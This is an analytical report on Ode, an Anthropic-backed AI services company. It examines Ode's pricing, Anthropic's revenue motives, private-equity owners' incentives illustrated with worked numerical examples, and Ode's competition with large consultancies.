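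Ode builds custom systems for a client's hardest problems. Casper brought a different kind of work, setting up Anthropic's existing products for many smaller tasks. It writes "skills", instructions that Claude can load for a particular job, and builds "connectors", which let Claude use a company's other software. It also supplies "context", the background information Claude needs about the business. The State of AI reports that Taylor told The Information that Anthropic's own tools can meet much of what companies need.

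The two firms had already combined these approaches at Sphera. Ode built the custom tool, and Casper automated work in customer support, consulting and project planning. According to Ode's release on the purchase, reproduced in Simplify's *Ode with Anthropic*, both teams worked in the same setup of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so each could use what the other had made. Rodney Zemmel of Blackstone praised the teams' joint work in the release, but he is not an independent source because he sits on Ode's board.

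### What Anthropic keeps for itself

Anthropic still sends its own engineers to some customers. MarketScale reports that a spokesperson told TechCrunch that Anthropic's Applied AI team would keep "strategic and mission-aligned deployments", and Inc. Russia adds that Ode would take the broader flow of corporate projects. Anthropic has not defined either term, and a broad reading of "strategic" would let it keep almost any project it wanted. A project for a very large customer might qualify as strategic, and one for a public-health agency as mission-aligned.

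Le Fil IA reports that Ode's clients usually own the software it builds for them and can use or resell it without paying royalties. LogicGate, for instance, sells its agent to other companies. Anthropic's own engineers, by contrast, try to keep ownership of the software they write and license it to the customer, and some companies have refused those terms. Ode's terms are better for a client that wants to sell the software.

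### When Ode uses a rival's model

Under its "Claude-first" policy, Ode prefers Anthropic products, including Claude Tag, which lets employees call on Claude in Slack conversations. Ode has not published a rule for when its engineers may use a competitor's model instead. They might do so if a client already has a contract with another supplier, if a specialised model transcribes speech more accurately, or if a small model from another company is much cheaper and good enough for simple, repetitive sorting.

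The best way to choose a model would be to run several on the same test cases and compare their errors and costs. A Claude-first policy makes this comparison less likely, because if Claude passes the tests, the engineers have little reason to find out whether another model would have done the job for half the price.

Siegel thinks the choice of model matters less than people suppose. According to Inc. Russia, he told TechCrunch that a corporate client needs a whole system fitted to the way it works, and that the model is only one part of that system. This is plausible for the authorisation example, where much of the effort goes into records, forms and fax machines. It is less true of Casper's work, because a skill or connector built inside an Anthropic product may need rebuilding if the client changes supplier. This strengthens the objection that Ode makes its clients dependent on Anthropic.

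### How clients pay

Consultants have traditionally charged by the hour. Ode usually charges a fixed fee, which came to a few million dollars for LogicGate. A hypothetical example shows how hourly, fixed and outcome-based pricing divide the risk.

Suppose Ode expects a project to take 8,000 hours and cost it $200 an hour, and the client expects to save $4 million in the first year. Ode could charge $300 an hour, a fixed $2.4 million, or $1.5 million plus 30% of the first year's savings.

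| What happens | Hourly | Fixed fee | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project goes to plan | Client pays $2.4 million; Ode makes $0.8 million | Client pays $2.4 million; Ode makes $0.8 million | Client pays $2.7 million; Ode makes $1.1 million |
| The work takes 10,000 hours | Client pays $3.0 million; Ode makes $1.0 million | Client pays $2.4 million; Ode makes $0.4 million | Client pays $2.7 million; Ode makes $0.7 million |
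| The work takes 8,000 hours but the system saves nothing | Client pays $2.4 million; Ode makes $0.8 million | Client pays $2.4 million; Ode makes $0.8 million | Client pays $1.5 million; Ode loses $0.1 million |

Hourly pricing suits Ode badly because engineers who use AI to write code faster would earn less for the same system. With a fixed fee, Ode pays for its own delays, but the client still takes the risk that the system is useless. Outcome-based pricing moves part of that risk to Ode, which charges more when the project succeeds.

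Proving what the system achieved is difficult. Le Fil IA reports that Ode's performance bonuses usually depend on targets for the EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) of a particular division of the client's business. Many things besides Ode's software affect EBITDA. Suppose the division's EBITDA rises by $4 million, with $3 million coming from a price increase and $1 million from the software. Ode's 30% would be $1.2 million if calculated on the whole rise, but $300,000 if calculated only on the software's contribution.

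Ode therefore negotiates the bonus after the client has signed, once an exploratory phase has produced data for a baseline. This gives both sides better figures, but the client commits to the project before it knows the full price. The Information's summary of its November article describes private-equity firms and AI developers as still working out how to charge for this kind of service.

Some of Ode's leaders suggested investing in clients alongside the private-equity firms, so that Ode would profit if a client became more valuable. Blackstone's staff rejected the idea and preferred performance bonuses. Yet all of Ode's clients from Blackstone's portfolio, including Citrin Cooperman, pay fixed fees. They may have signed before Ode began to offer bonuses widely, or their managers may prefer to know the cost in advance.

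Hyde, a competitor backed by Bain Capital Ventures and General Catalyst, has gone further with results-based pricing. It sends two engineers for about four weeks, charges a recurring fee for its platform and ties nearly half of its contracted revenue to results, Le Fil IA reports. This isn't directly comparable with Ode's figure of under 10%, which is a share of clients rather than revenue. Hyde's results may also be easier to measure. One of its targets is the number of cars a client sells, which is much simpler to measure than the effect of one software system on a division's EBITDA.

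## Anthropic's reasons for founding a services company

Anthropic's public reason for founding Ode is that it needs more capacity to help businesses use Claude. In May, Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, said business demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model". A bank, for example, can buy access to Claude in minutes, but using it to process loan applications takes engineers who understand both the model and the bank. Integrators supply such engineers to the largest enterprises, but Anthropic argued that Ode's intended customers, such as community banks and regional health systems, don't have the staff to build and maintain systems that use Claude.

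Anthropic and its partners also gave a technical reason in their joint release. They said Claude's abilities change every month or even every week, so the systems that companies build on it have to change too. Ode's engineers would work closely with Anthropic's research and product teams and could plan for these changes from the start. Any new consultancy would have added engineers, but this reason helps explain why Anthropic wanted one tied to itself. It is less clear why Anthropic couldn't have given existing consultancies the same early information.

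Demand for Claude was growing fast. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) puts Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth at 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second, when the partners announced Ode, and 45% in the third. But these figures cover all of Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic hasn't said how many mid-sized companies wanted Claude and could not find anyone to install it.

Many smaller companies have adopted Anthropic's products without Ode's help. Financial Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. They included over half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and over 30% of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Even if they had included every company on both lists, more than 9,000 would be on neither. Many of those are probably software firms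 with plenty of engineers, so Anthropic may still be right that community banks need help.

### Revenue that continues after the project

Anthropic may have founded Ode to make its own revenue steadier or to spread it over more customers. Both motives are inferred from Anthropic's prospectus, and Anthropic has not stated either.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay according to how much they use Claude. A client pays Ode to build a system, then pays for Claude every time the system runs. Hobart describes a similar effect among programmers. They pay Anthropic for help writing software, and some of that software then uses Claude itself, which gives Anthropic something like an annuity.

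Anthropic could earn more from Ode's clients using Claude than from its share of Ode's profits. Suppose 40 clients each pay Ode a fixed $2.4 million, of which $0.8 million is profit, and then spend $1 million a year on Claude. If Anthropic owns a fifth of Ode, its share of the profit is $6.4 million, earned once. WXXI News' *Anthropic is preparing to go public* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps about 85% of Claude revenue, so it would keep $34 million a year from the same clients. Hornstein likewise linked the purchase of Casper Studios to Claude's growth among businesses.

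Anthropic particularly needs lasting revenue because its largest costs are fixed years ahead. Kahn reports that the company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, and must pay much of that even if customers don't use the capacity. But many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has started to offer discounts to businesses that promise a minimum amount over several years. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, roughly 2% of its computing commitments.

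Once a client's staff use a system every day, switching to another model takes work, because the client has to test the new model on its own cases, rewrite instructions and perhaps retrain staff. This protects Anthropic less than a contract does, since the client may still switch. An analyst named Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, thinks Anthropic needs to make switching difficult by becoming part of how its customers operate. The technology journalist Casey Newton gave WXXI News a reason for urgency. He said Anthropic has earned high margins because it arguably had the best model for most of the past year or two, and that its competitors keep improving.

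### A few large customers

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts total revenue for that period at $33.24 billion, so the five spent about $8.3 billion, or $1.7 billion each on average. None accounted for more than 10% of revenue. Revenue was more concentrated in 2025, when two customers accounted for 12% each, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*.

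Relying on customers this large is risky because they can afford to build their own tools. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology but have more recently pushed their staff towards in-house alternatives. A regional health system is very unlikely to train a rival to Claude. A thousand mid-sized clients would also be safer than one very large client with the same total spending, because they wouldn't all leave at once unless something went wrong with Claude itself.

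### The cloud companies

Anthropic also relies on a few companies to sell Claude. In 2025, 47% of its revenue came from sales through Amazon and Google, which offer Claude to businesses that already have cloud accounts with them. Reuters calculates in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that the two companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar. Sales through cloud companies made up 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, by which time Microsoft was also selling Claude.

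The fees seem to have risen steeply. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic paid its channel partners $2.7 billion more in that half-year than in the same months of 2025. Its cloud sales were about $7.8 billion. If the whole increase went to the cloud companies, they kept at least 35 cents of each dollar of those sales, but Anthropic also counts other sellers as channel partners.

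Anthropic sees advantages in selling Claude through cloud companies, because they have huge sales forces and customers who already trust them. It has also warned investors that these companies could favour their own AI models over Claude. Ode, which no cloud company controls, gives Anthropic a way to reach businesses through people whose job is to deploy Claude.

Finding customers through Ode may not reduce the fees Anthropic pays cloud providers for selling Claude. A hospital group that keeps its records on Amazon's servers has good reasons to buy Claude through Amazon too, since it already has a contract, a security review and a monthly bill there. Amazon would then still take a share of the revenue, even though Ode found the customer. Neither Anthropic nor Ode has published how Ode's clients buy Claude.

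### Why Anthropic didn't do it all in-house

Anthropic already had engineers who did this kind of work. In September 2025 it planned to expand its Applied AI team fivefold within the year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Its head of forward-deployed engineering for the Americas, Garvan Doyle, is quoted in the July launch release published by Hellman & Friedman. The practical choice was therefore whether to keep enlarging this group or to put many of the additional engineers in another company.

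If Anthropic had kept the engineers in-house, it would have received all of the profit, chosen the projects and heard directly from clients about what Claude did badly. It would not have needed the agreement of eight financial investors. An in-house team would also have had little reason to install a competitor's model, which Ode's engineers may sometimes do.

The main argument against Anthropic doing this work itself is the number of people it would need. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and thezvi cites its figure of more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee. Consulting brings in far less per person. At a hypothetical $300 an hour, an engineer who bills 2,000 hours a year earns $600,000 for the firm. A thousand such engineers would have increased Anthropic's staff by 19% and brought in $600 million, less than 1% of its annualised revenue of about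 $81 billion in October.

Lower margins are a weaker reason than they seem. If those engineers cost $200 an hour, the service's margin would be a third, compared with 85% for Claude. But the service would be so small relative to the rest of the business that Anthropic's overall margin would fall only from 85% to about 84.6%. Investors would hardly notice unless the service became many times larger.

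Managers' time may have mattered more. Outlook Business reports that Rao spends 30% to 40% of his time on buying computing power and considers those decisions among the hardest in the company. A thousand consultants would need their own recruitment, sales and management. At Ode, Chris Taylor and his colleagues mainly handle that work, so Anthropic's engineers can concentrate on its products and the customers it keeps, though Applied AI staff also work on Ode's projects.

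Outside capital was more useful to Anthropic when the partners began to negotiate than it would be now. At the end of 2025, around the time the talks started, Anthropic had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments and had just made an operating loss of about $8 billion for the year. By the end of September 2026 it had $131.85 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to SmartAsset. Providing Ode's full $1.5 billion alone would have taken about 7% of these funds at the end of 2025, compared with about 1% now. The other investors' reported $1.2 billion could pay 1,000 engineers $400,000 a year each for three years without any revenue from clients.

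The investors' access to clients explains the continued partnership better than money alone, since by then Anthropic could easily have paid for the whole company. Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman have more reason to recommend Ode to their portfolio companies when they own part of it. Anthropic could instead have paid them a commission for introductions, but that would not have given them a stake in whether the projects worked.

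Founding a separate company has not solved the shortage of engineers. In November, The Information reported that private-equity firms and AI developers were still working out how to hire enough engineers for these ventures. Ode and Anthropic's in-house team recruit similar people, so each may make hiring harder for the other. Buying Fractional AI and Casper Studios brought in whole teams at once, but Anthropic could have bought both firms itself.

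On balance, the strongest arguments for a separate company are access to clients and keeping a large consulting staff out of Anthropic. The financial arguments were reasonable in early 2026 but have since become much weaker.

### How much clients would have to spend

Anthropic could lose its entire reported $300 million investment in Ode without much harm. The amount is tiny compared with its cash and equals 0.9% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. At October's rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than a day and a half.

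Based on the same figures, it would be hard for Ode to noticeably affect Anthropic's revenue. One possible threshold is 1% of the annualised $81 billion, or $810 million a year. Another is the revenue Anthropic would lose if one of its five largest customers left, which averages about $2.2 billion a year at the pace of the first nine months. How many clients Ode would need depends on how much each one spends on Claude.

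| Annual spending on Claude per client | Clients needed for 1% of Anthropic's revenue | Clients needed to replace one average top-five customer |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 8,100 | about 22,000 |
| $1 million | 810 | about 2,200 |
| $10 million | 81 | about 220 |

Few mid-sized companies are likely to reach the bottom row, because only about 250 Anthropic customers spend $10 million or more a year. Around 1,900 spend at least $1 million, a more plausible target for a successful Ode client. If Ode's 160 or so engineers worked in teams of four and each project took a year, they would finish 40 projects annually and need about 20 years to reach 810 clients. With 1,000 engineers, it would take a little over three years. Both estimates assume that no engineers leave or spend time maintaining old systems.

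A client's spending could grow after Ode's project ends. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic's customers from September 2025 were together spending about nine times as much a year later, even counting those who had left. At that rate, an Ode client that began at $200,000 would reach $1.8 million in a year. However, the average includes technology companies that adopted AI programming tools during an extraordinary boom. A medical group won't send nine times as many authorisation requests next year, so its spending would grow mainly if it gave Claude other work.

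Even $1 million a year is a lot to spend on a single process. A medical group that files 2,000 authorisation requests a month would have to use about $42 worth of Claude on each one. An hour of an office worker's time costs an American employer roughly the same, so the system might save the group very little. To spend $1 million sensibly, the group would need to use Claude for many kinds of work.

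A software company can reach that sum much more easily, because it can provide one system to all its customers. If PointClickCare's authorisation tools used $33 worth of Claude a year for each of its 30,000 or so care providers, the total would be about $1 million. At $33 a month, it would be about $12 million, enough to put PointClickCare among Anthropic's 250 or so largest customers. This may be one reason Ode's first named clients were software companies, although they are also quicker to adopt AI. A few such clients could bring Anthropic more revenue than hundreds of community banks.

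## The private-equity owners' case for using it across their companies

The private-equity firms could profit from Ode even if Ode earned little. Buyers usually price a company at a multiple of its EBITDA, so an AI system that raises annual EBITDA by $1 million might add $10 million or more to the sale price. That gain goes to the owner's funds, whoever employed the engineers who built the system. A firm that owns hundreds of companies therefore has good reason to want a supplier it can send to many of them.

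### Why the investors' own companies came first

New suppliers often struggle to win their first contracts because clients can't easily tell whether they are any good. An owner's introduction removes much of that problem. Blackstone can introduce Ode to about 275 companies, whose managers have reason to listen because an owner normally sets their financial targets and has a say in whether they keep their jobs.

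An owner also sees its companies' accounts. It can spot a company that spends far more than the others on processing invoices, suggest a project there and check later whether the cost fell. According to Columbia Business School's write-up of a talk by Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, the firm looks for patterns in information from 250 companies and 13,000 real-estate assets.

Blackstone used the same network when it decided to invest in Anthropic. In an interview posted on Dailymotion, a Blackstone representative said the firm had asked technology chiefs across 270 companies what they wanted to build on, and that their strong interest in Anthropic gave it the confidence to buy a stake. According to Financial Express, Blackstone first tried to get AI into its companies by working with consultancies and small specialist firms, and conceived Ode after seeing what was still missing.

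The owners also hope to repeat in one company what worked in another. This is easiest when the companies are alike, because a method that works for one accounting-software company will probably work for the next. Hg, Anthropic's partner in the planned European venture, mostly owns mid-sized business-software companies. The *Global Private Equity Report* (2025) from Bain, a management consultancy, describes Hg using AI across its portfolio to translate programs from outdated programming languages into modern ones.

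Blackstone's companies are much more varied. A maker of garage-door openers and an accounting firm have few processes in common beyond general ones such as financial reporting. Ode's terms also limit copying, because clients usually own the software it builds for them. Even two accounting firms may want different systems. Bacudo (2026), in *Baker Tilly teams with Ode &amp; Anthropic on AI tools*, reports that Ode's work for Baker Tilly is meant to reflect the firm's own methods and professional standards. Ode's engineers can mainly carry experience from client to client, such as which tasks Claude handles badly and how to connect it to a common accounting package. That might save weeks, but each client would still need its own project.

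### What the investors have said

Gray has explained Blackstone's reasons more fully than the other investors have explained theirs. In the interview transcribed in Blackstone's *Jon Gray on CNBC*, he said that the firm's 275 companies were very interested in Anthropic's technology but were asking, "Can you help me change the workflow?" He wanted the new company to help businesses that didn't know how to use powerful models in marketing, compliance or financial reporting.

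He gave more detail that month at an event for Blackstone's clients, which Blackstone (2026) also transcribed. He said the portfolio companies' engineers were already using Claude Code, but other departments were finding it hard to change how they worked. He expected the new company to become "quite large", but was most excited about bringing the technology to Blackstone's own companies. He also said that Anthropic's chief financial officer and much of its finance team had come from Blackstone's private-equity business, which may have made it easier for the two firms to work together.

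Patrick Healy of Hellman & Friedman called the near-term value to his firm's companies "substantial". Marc Nachmann of Goldman Sachs expected the venture to help the portfolio companies in Goldman's asset-management business and other companies of similar size. None of the three gave a figure for the savings or extra revenue they expected.

Blackstone's best-known number comes from an interview on 23 April, eleven days before the partners announced the company. Gray said that spending on large language models at Blackstone's companies had risen 15-fold "off of a small base". A transcript is on Dailymotion, and Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone’s Gray Cites AI Build-Out as Top Driver for Firm* (2026) identifies it as a Bloomberg Television interview. Gray did not say in the interview how long the increase took. The claim that it took a year comes from Podcast Digest's *Jon Gray on Private Credit,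 AI Infrastructure &amp; an All-Weather Firm*, a machine-written summary.

A 15-fold rise is hard to interpret without the starting amount. If the average company spent $2,000 a year before, it would now spend $30,000, about as much as a few software licences. If it spent $100,000, it would now spend $1.5 million, and the 270 companies together would spend about $400 million. A handful of software companies with many programmers could also account for most of the increase.

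Gray also said on CNBC, in an undated interview that appears in Blackstone's *In the News*, that demand for language models at Blackstone's companies had grown sevenfold in six months. At a steady pace that would be 49-fold in a year, so this figure and the earlier one probably cover different periods or measure different things.

Both figures show that Blackstone's companies were adopting AI quickly before Ode existed, which makes it less likely that a shortage of outside engineers was holding back every kind of use. Gray's account could still be right if most of the new spending went on programming tools, which engineers can start using by themselves, while finance and compliance departments lagged behind. Gray did not break the spending down by department, and higher spending doesn't show that the companies earned more as a result.

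### The pool of customers

Of Ode's investors, only Blackstone has given a recent count of the companies it owns.

| Investor | Number of companies | Known sectors or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Blackstone | about 275 | Very broad, including accounting and home equipment |
| Hellman & Friedman | more than 100 since 1984, including companies it has sold | Technology, financial services, health care, consumer services and retail, information and business services |
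| Goldman Sachs | no count in the launch release | Private equity, growth companies, real estate and infrastructure |
| Apollo | no count in the launch release | Education publishing (Cengage) and photo products (Shutterfly) |
| General Atlantic, Leonard Green, GIC and Sequoia | no count in the launch release | No sectors given in the launch release |

These counts can't simply be added. Two investors may hold shares in the same company, and many companies will be too small for a project that costs millions of dollars or too large to count as mid-sized. Some already have enough engineers.

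Anthropic and its partners named health care, manufacturing, financial services, retail, real estate and infrastructure as promising industries. Ode has so far reached only a small part of this market.

Chamberlain Group, a Blackstone portfolio company that makes garage-door openers, is an Ode client. Parekh, citing an August Wall Street Journal report, describes teams of three Ode engineers helping it build a "digital doorman". The service uses cameras to recognise familiar faces, report deliveries and learn a household's routine. Chamberlain expected to fit three million cameras to homes in 2026. Chamberlain is the only publicly known client that resembles the manufacturers in Anthropic's May announcement.

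Chamberlain now expects this business to bring in $500 million a year by 2030, up from an earlier projection of at most $160 million. If that happened, the extra revenue would matter far more to Blackstone than a saving on paperwork. But the forecast is for four years ahead and comes from a company Blackstone owns. Cameras, marketing and subscription prices will also affect revenue, and Chamberlain has not said how much of the increase it expects from Ode's work.

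### How far an owner can direct a purchase

A private-equity firm rarely signs its companies' contracts with suppliers, but it can influence which suppliers they choose. If it holds a majority of the votes, it can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive, so a manager who rejects the owner's preferred supplier must be ready to explain why. The directors still have duties to the company itself, which can conflict with the owner's interest in Ode.

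Private-equity owners use their power over their companies in different ways. Bain says Vista Equity Partners, a software investor that does not back Ode, requires each of its more than 85 companies to submit AI goals and estimates of the benefits every year. Vista's specialists then work with the managers and track the results. A company could meet such a requirement with any supplier or with its own staff.

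Apollo, which has invested in Ode, relies more on advice. It set up a central team that assesses AI suppliers, asks each company for three to five possible uses and introduces managers to suitable specialists. Apollo can recommend Ode through this team. But it holds a minority stake in Cengage, one of the companies Bain discusses, so other shareholders could outvote it there.

Hg prefers to let managers persuade one another. David Toms, its head of research, told Bain that managers want to hear from "other people in the arena" and are more receptive to each other than to someone from the owner. If he is right, a satisfied client may help Ode more than an instruction from Blackstone. Employees may also resist, which Bain calls "organ rejection", and an owner can't prevent that by choosing the supplier.

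The investors' companies also have other ways to get Claude installed. Before the partners settled their terms, Axios thought it unlikely that the private-equity deals with Anthropic or OpenAI would be exclusive. On 19 May, about two weeks after Ode was announced, Anthropic named KPMG a preferred consultant for private equity. KPMG (2026) said the two would jointly develop Claude-based products for portfolio companies. A Blackstone company that wanted Claude but not Ode could therefore hire KPMG instead.

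Public evidence suggests that the owners can get Ode a meeting with almost any company they control and press managers to produce a plan for AI. There is no public sign that any owner has ordered a company to hire Ode.

### Sales to independent companies

In August, according to Parekh, Ode planned to sell far beyond private equity, and its chief executive, Chris Taylor, called the pipeline of possible customers immense. Le Fil IA reports that Ode has several dozen clients, and some of them are probably already independent of its private-equity owners.

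It is hard to tell from the publicly named clients how many of Ode's clients belong to its private-equity owners, because company announcements don't always mention who owns the client. Citrin Cooperman's August release names Blackstone as a founder of Ode but leaves out that Blackstone also owns Citrin Cooperman, an accounting group. MergerLinks (2025), a database of company sales, lists Blackstone as the group's buyer and New Mountain Capital as the seller. The July release from Ode with Anthropic and LogicGate doesn't state who owns LogicGate.

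Business from independent clients would be better evidence that Ode is worth its price, because their owners don't profit from Ode's success and their managers can choose any supplier. Repeat orders from them would be even better evidence, because a first project may only show that the sales pitch was good.

### How a saving raises the sale price

Suppose a private-equity firm owns a company with an EBITDA of $20 million a year. Buyers are paying 12 times EBITDA for similar businesses, so the company would sell for $240 million. This ratio of sale price to EBITDA is called the exit multiple.

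Ode builds a system that saves the company $2 million a year and costs $0.3 million a year to run. EBITDA rises by the difference, $1.7 million. If the buyer applies the same multiple to the higher profit, the sale price rises by:

$1.7 million × 12 = $20.4 million

Suppose only a third of the saving lasts, perhaps because staff go back to checking everything by hand. The company saves about $0.67 million a year but still pays the full running cost, so EBITDA rises by only $0.37 million. The gain in the sale price falls to about $4.4 million. Losing two-thirds of the saving removes almost four-fifths of the gain.

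The table adds a one-off fee of $2.4 million for building the system.

| | No project | Whole saving lasts | A third of the saving lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual EBITDA | $20.0 million | $21.7 million | about $20.4 million |
| Sale price at 12 times EBITDA | $240.0 million | $260.4 million | $244.4 million |
| Gain in price | none | $20.4 million | $4.4 million |
| Gain after the fee | none | $18.0 million | $2.0 million |

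The project breaks even at the sale if a quarter of the saving lasts. The company would also keep whatever it had saved before the sale, which the table leaves out.

Debt increases the owner's percentage gain. Private-equity firms usually borrow part of the price of a company, and the lenders receive only what they are owed. If this company had $120 million of debt, its shares would be worth $120 million without the project. An extra $20.4 million would raise the value of the shares by 17%, but the price of the whole company by only 8.5%.

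The same figures show why Blackstone might care more about its companies than about its stake in Ode. If it lost the whole $300 million it reportedly committed, seventeen successful projects like this one, each worth $18 million after the fee, would more than make up for the loss. If only a third of each saving lasted, it would take 150 projects. The gains and the loss might fall on different Blackstone funds, though, and therefore on different clients.

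### When a buyer would refuse to pay

A buyer pays 12 times EBITDA because it expects the profit to continue for years. It will pay less, or nothing, for a saving that may disappear.

Timing is often a problem. If the company switched the system on three months before the sale, the seller would have only one quarter of results and would ask the buyer to assume that the rest of the year would be as good. A careful buyer would have its accountants check the claimed saving against wages and invoices actually paid, and might then count only the $0.5 million saved so far.

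Competition is a more basic problem, because if every company in the industry can buy a similar system, customers will sooner or later demand lower prices. An accounting firm that prepares a tax return in half the time may have to charge less for it, passing the saving to its clients. A buyer of the firm who expected this would treat the higher profit as temporary. A system that depends on something competitors can't easily obtain, such as years of the company's own records, should hold its value better.

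The buyer will also look at the running costs. If the AI model's supplier doubled its price, raising the annual cost from $0.3 million to $0.6 million, the company would be worth $3.6 million less at the same multiple. The buyer would want to know whether the system could use another model and who would maintain it after the sale. It would also check whether the seller had excluded any of these costs from EBITDA as one-off spending.

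Some buyers might also refuse to pay $20 million for the system because they plan to replace it. A competitor with its own AI engineers could install its own within months of buying the company.

The multiple may also change. In May, Gray warned Blackstone's clients that buyers would pay lower multiples for software and many other white-collar businesses, because nobody knows how much AI will disrupt them. He told them not to count on the multiples of 20 that some of these companies had fetched a year earlier. In the example, a fall from 12 to 11 would lower the improved company's price to $238.7 million, slightly less than it was worth before the project.

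This gives owners a defensive reason to hire Ode. Suppose buyers paid 12 times EBITDA for companies that had adapted to AI but only 11 times for those that had not. The unimproved company would then sell for $220 million and the improved one for $260.4 million, so the project would be worth about $40 million. Lichtenberg offers some support for this, citing a figure that 85% of buyers now consider AI-enabled finance departments when they value a company. The article doesn't identify who surveyed those buyers or how many were surveyed. Buyers could also consider these departments without raising their offers by a full multiple of EBITDA.

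### Evidence from companies under private-equity ownership

Bain's 2025 report includes a September 2024 survey of private investors who together managed $3.2 trillion. They said that most of their companies were testing or developing generative AI, and that nearly 20% had put it into regular use and were seeing "concrete results".

Bain's survey supports the owners' claim that many companies needed help to get beyond trials, but it is much weaker evidence about returns. The investors were describing their own companies, and Bain did not say how many answered. It also did not define what counted as a concrete result, so a company that had saved $50,000 could count as a success alongside one that had saved $5 million. Bain also sells advice on AI to private-equity firms and has since become a partner in OpenAI's Deployment Company.

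The survey is also dated. It took place about twenty months before Ode launched, and AI models can now do much more of the work, so the share of companies with results has probably grown. Changing people's routines may not have become easier nearly as fast, and Gray still described it as the main challenge in 2026.

Bain gives more specific figures for individual cases. At Cengage, an education publisher, costs fell by 40% in "select content production processes" and by 15% in customer care. Shutterfly, which Apollo owns, earned $5 million in new revenue in a year from a feature that fills photo books automatically. Vista reported that programming productivity rose by up to 30% at companies that had widely adopted AI coding tools.

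Large percentage improvements like these can have a small effect on a whole company. If content production made up a tenth of a publisher's costs, and AI improved a quarter of that work, a 40% saving there would lower total costs by 1%. Shutterfly's $5 million is revenue, so the profit would be smaller. The examples all predate Ode, and Bain chose them to illustrate what successful firms do, so they don't show how often similar projects fail.

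Accordion's *Private markets managers step up AI adoption but pace varies* (2026) found that portfolio companies were adopting AI more slowly than the investment firms themselves. Blackstone began its data-science work in 2015 and has more than 50 specialists. A mid-sized company it buys may have none, which is a good reason for the owner to look for outside engineers.

Private-equity ownership may also make some AI projects harder. BCG (2025), another consultancy, argues that quarterly EBITDA targets discourage the heavy spending that a major change requires, and that owners often sell after about five years, possibly before the investment has paid off. The same presentation cites a global study with a sample of 1,250, but the sample size doesn't prove this argument, which is about how private equity works.

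If the invented company's owner plans to sell in two years, a tool that saves $1.7 million a year within six months would suit it better than a complete redesign that lowers EBITDA by $3 million a year until 2030, even if the redesign would eventually save far more. At a multiple of 12, selling halfway through the redesign could lower the sale price by $36 million unless the buyer was willing to pay for results it had not yet seen. Owners will therefore tend to prefer smaller projects with quick savings, though Chamberlain's plan for 2030 suggests that Blackstone sometimes accepts a longer wait.

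None of this evidence compares similar companies with and without an AI project, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of new managers, higher prices or a growing market. Blackstone could make such a comparison better than most researchers, because it sees the accounts of 275 companies and Ode can serve only a few of them at a time. But the companies that volunteer first are probably the best prepared, so for a fair result Blackstone would have to choose at random which of the willing companies went first and compare their profits with those of the companies still waiting.

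## How consultancies see it, as a rival and as a partner

Accenture, Deloitte and other large consultancies already sell the kind of work Ode does, and many of them install Claude for their clients. Ode could therefore take projects from firms that Anthropic relies on to reach customers. How much this hurts the consultancies depends on which clients Ode pursues and whether Anthropic gives Ode help that they can't get.

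### The case that Ode is a rival

Lichtenberg sees Ode as a direct competitor of the largest consultancies, with two advantages over them. Anthropic makes the model that Ode installs, and Ode's investors can introduce it to hundreds of companies they own. A consultancy usually has to win over a company's managers by itself. Lichtenberg also expects Ode to charge a fraction of what the biggest strategy consultancies do, but gives no prices for either.

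Inc. Russia reports that Blackstone tried consultancies and specialist firms before Ode, and that none could do high-quality work on a large scale. Ode may therefore be doing some projects at Blackstone's companies that a consultancy would have done a year earlier.

Ode also staffs its projects differently, sending three or four experienced engineers. Large consultancies sell what Mint's *Accenture grapples with the dawn of AI era after share slide* calls "pyramids of staff", with a few senior people above many junior ones. Accenture has almost 800,000 employees, most of them in cheaper locations such as India and the Philippines. TechCrunch's podcast interview with Ode's leaders centered on whether a handful of engineers can replace "an army of consultants". If they can, clients will need fewer junior consultants, and consultancies will lose revenue even from the clients they keep.

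So far Ode is much too small to do this damage itself. If each of its 160 or so engineers billed $600,000 a year, Ode's annual revenue would be $96 million. Accenture had revenue of $74.2 billion in the year to August, according to Mint's *Accenture expects higher AI spending by clients as token costs fall*, so Accenture takes in $96 million in about half a day.

### Bek's argument and the six-to-one ratio

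Julien Bek, a partner at Ode investor Sequoia Capital, makes a broader case against traditional service firms in Sequoia's *Services*. He argues that the next model may make a start-up's AI tool unnecessary, while a firm that sells finished work benefits from every better model because the work becomes cheaper to do. In his example, a business pays $10,000 a year for accounting software and $120,000 for an accountant to close the books. An AI firm that closed the books itself could compete for the $120,000.

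Bek thinks such firms should start with rule-based work that companies already outsource, even if the rules are complicated. Replacing an outside supplier is easier than reorganising employees, and the company already has a budget for the work. TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026), a summary of an interview, gives the example of Sierra, which charges $5 for each customer-service request its AI resolves, compared with about $20 for a human agent.

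Lichtenberg describes Anthropic's venture as "essentially that thesis, capitalized and staffed". Ode fits the thesis only loosely, because it mostly builds systems that its clients' own employees use. Its project for Baker Tilly, for instance, is meant to support the accounting firm's staff. A company that followed Bek's advice would instead sell finished tax returns directly to Baker Tilly's customers.

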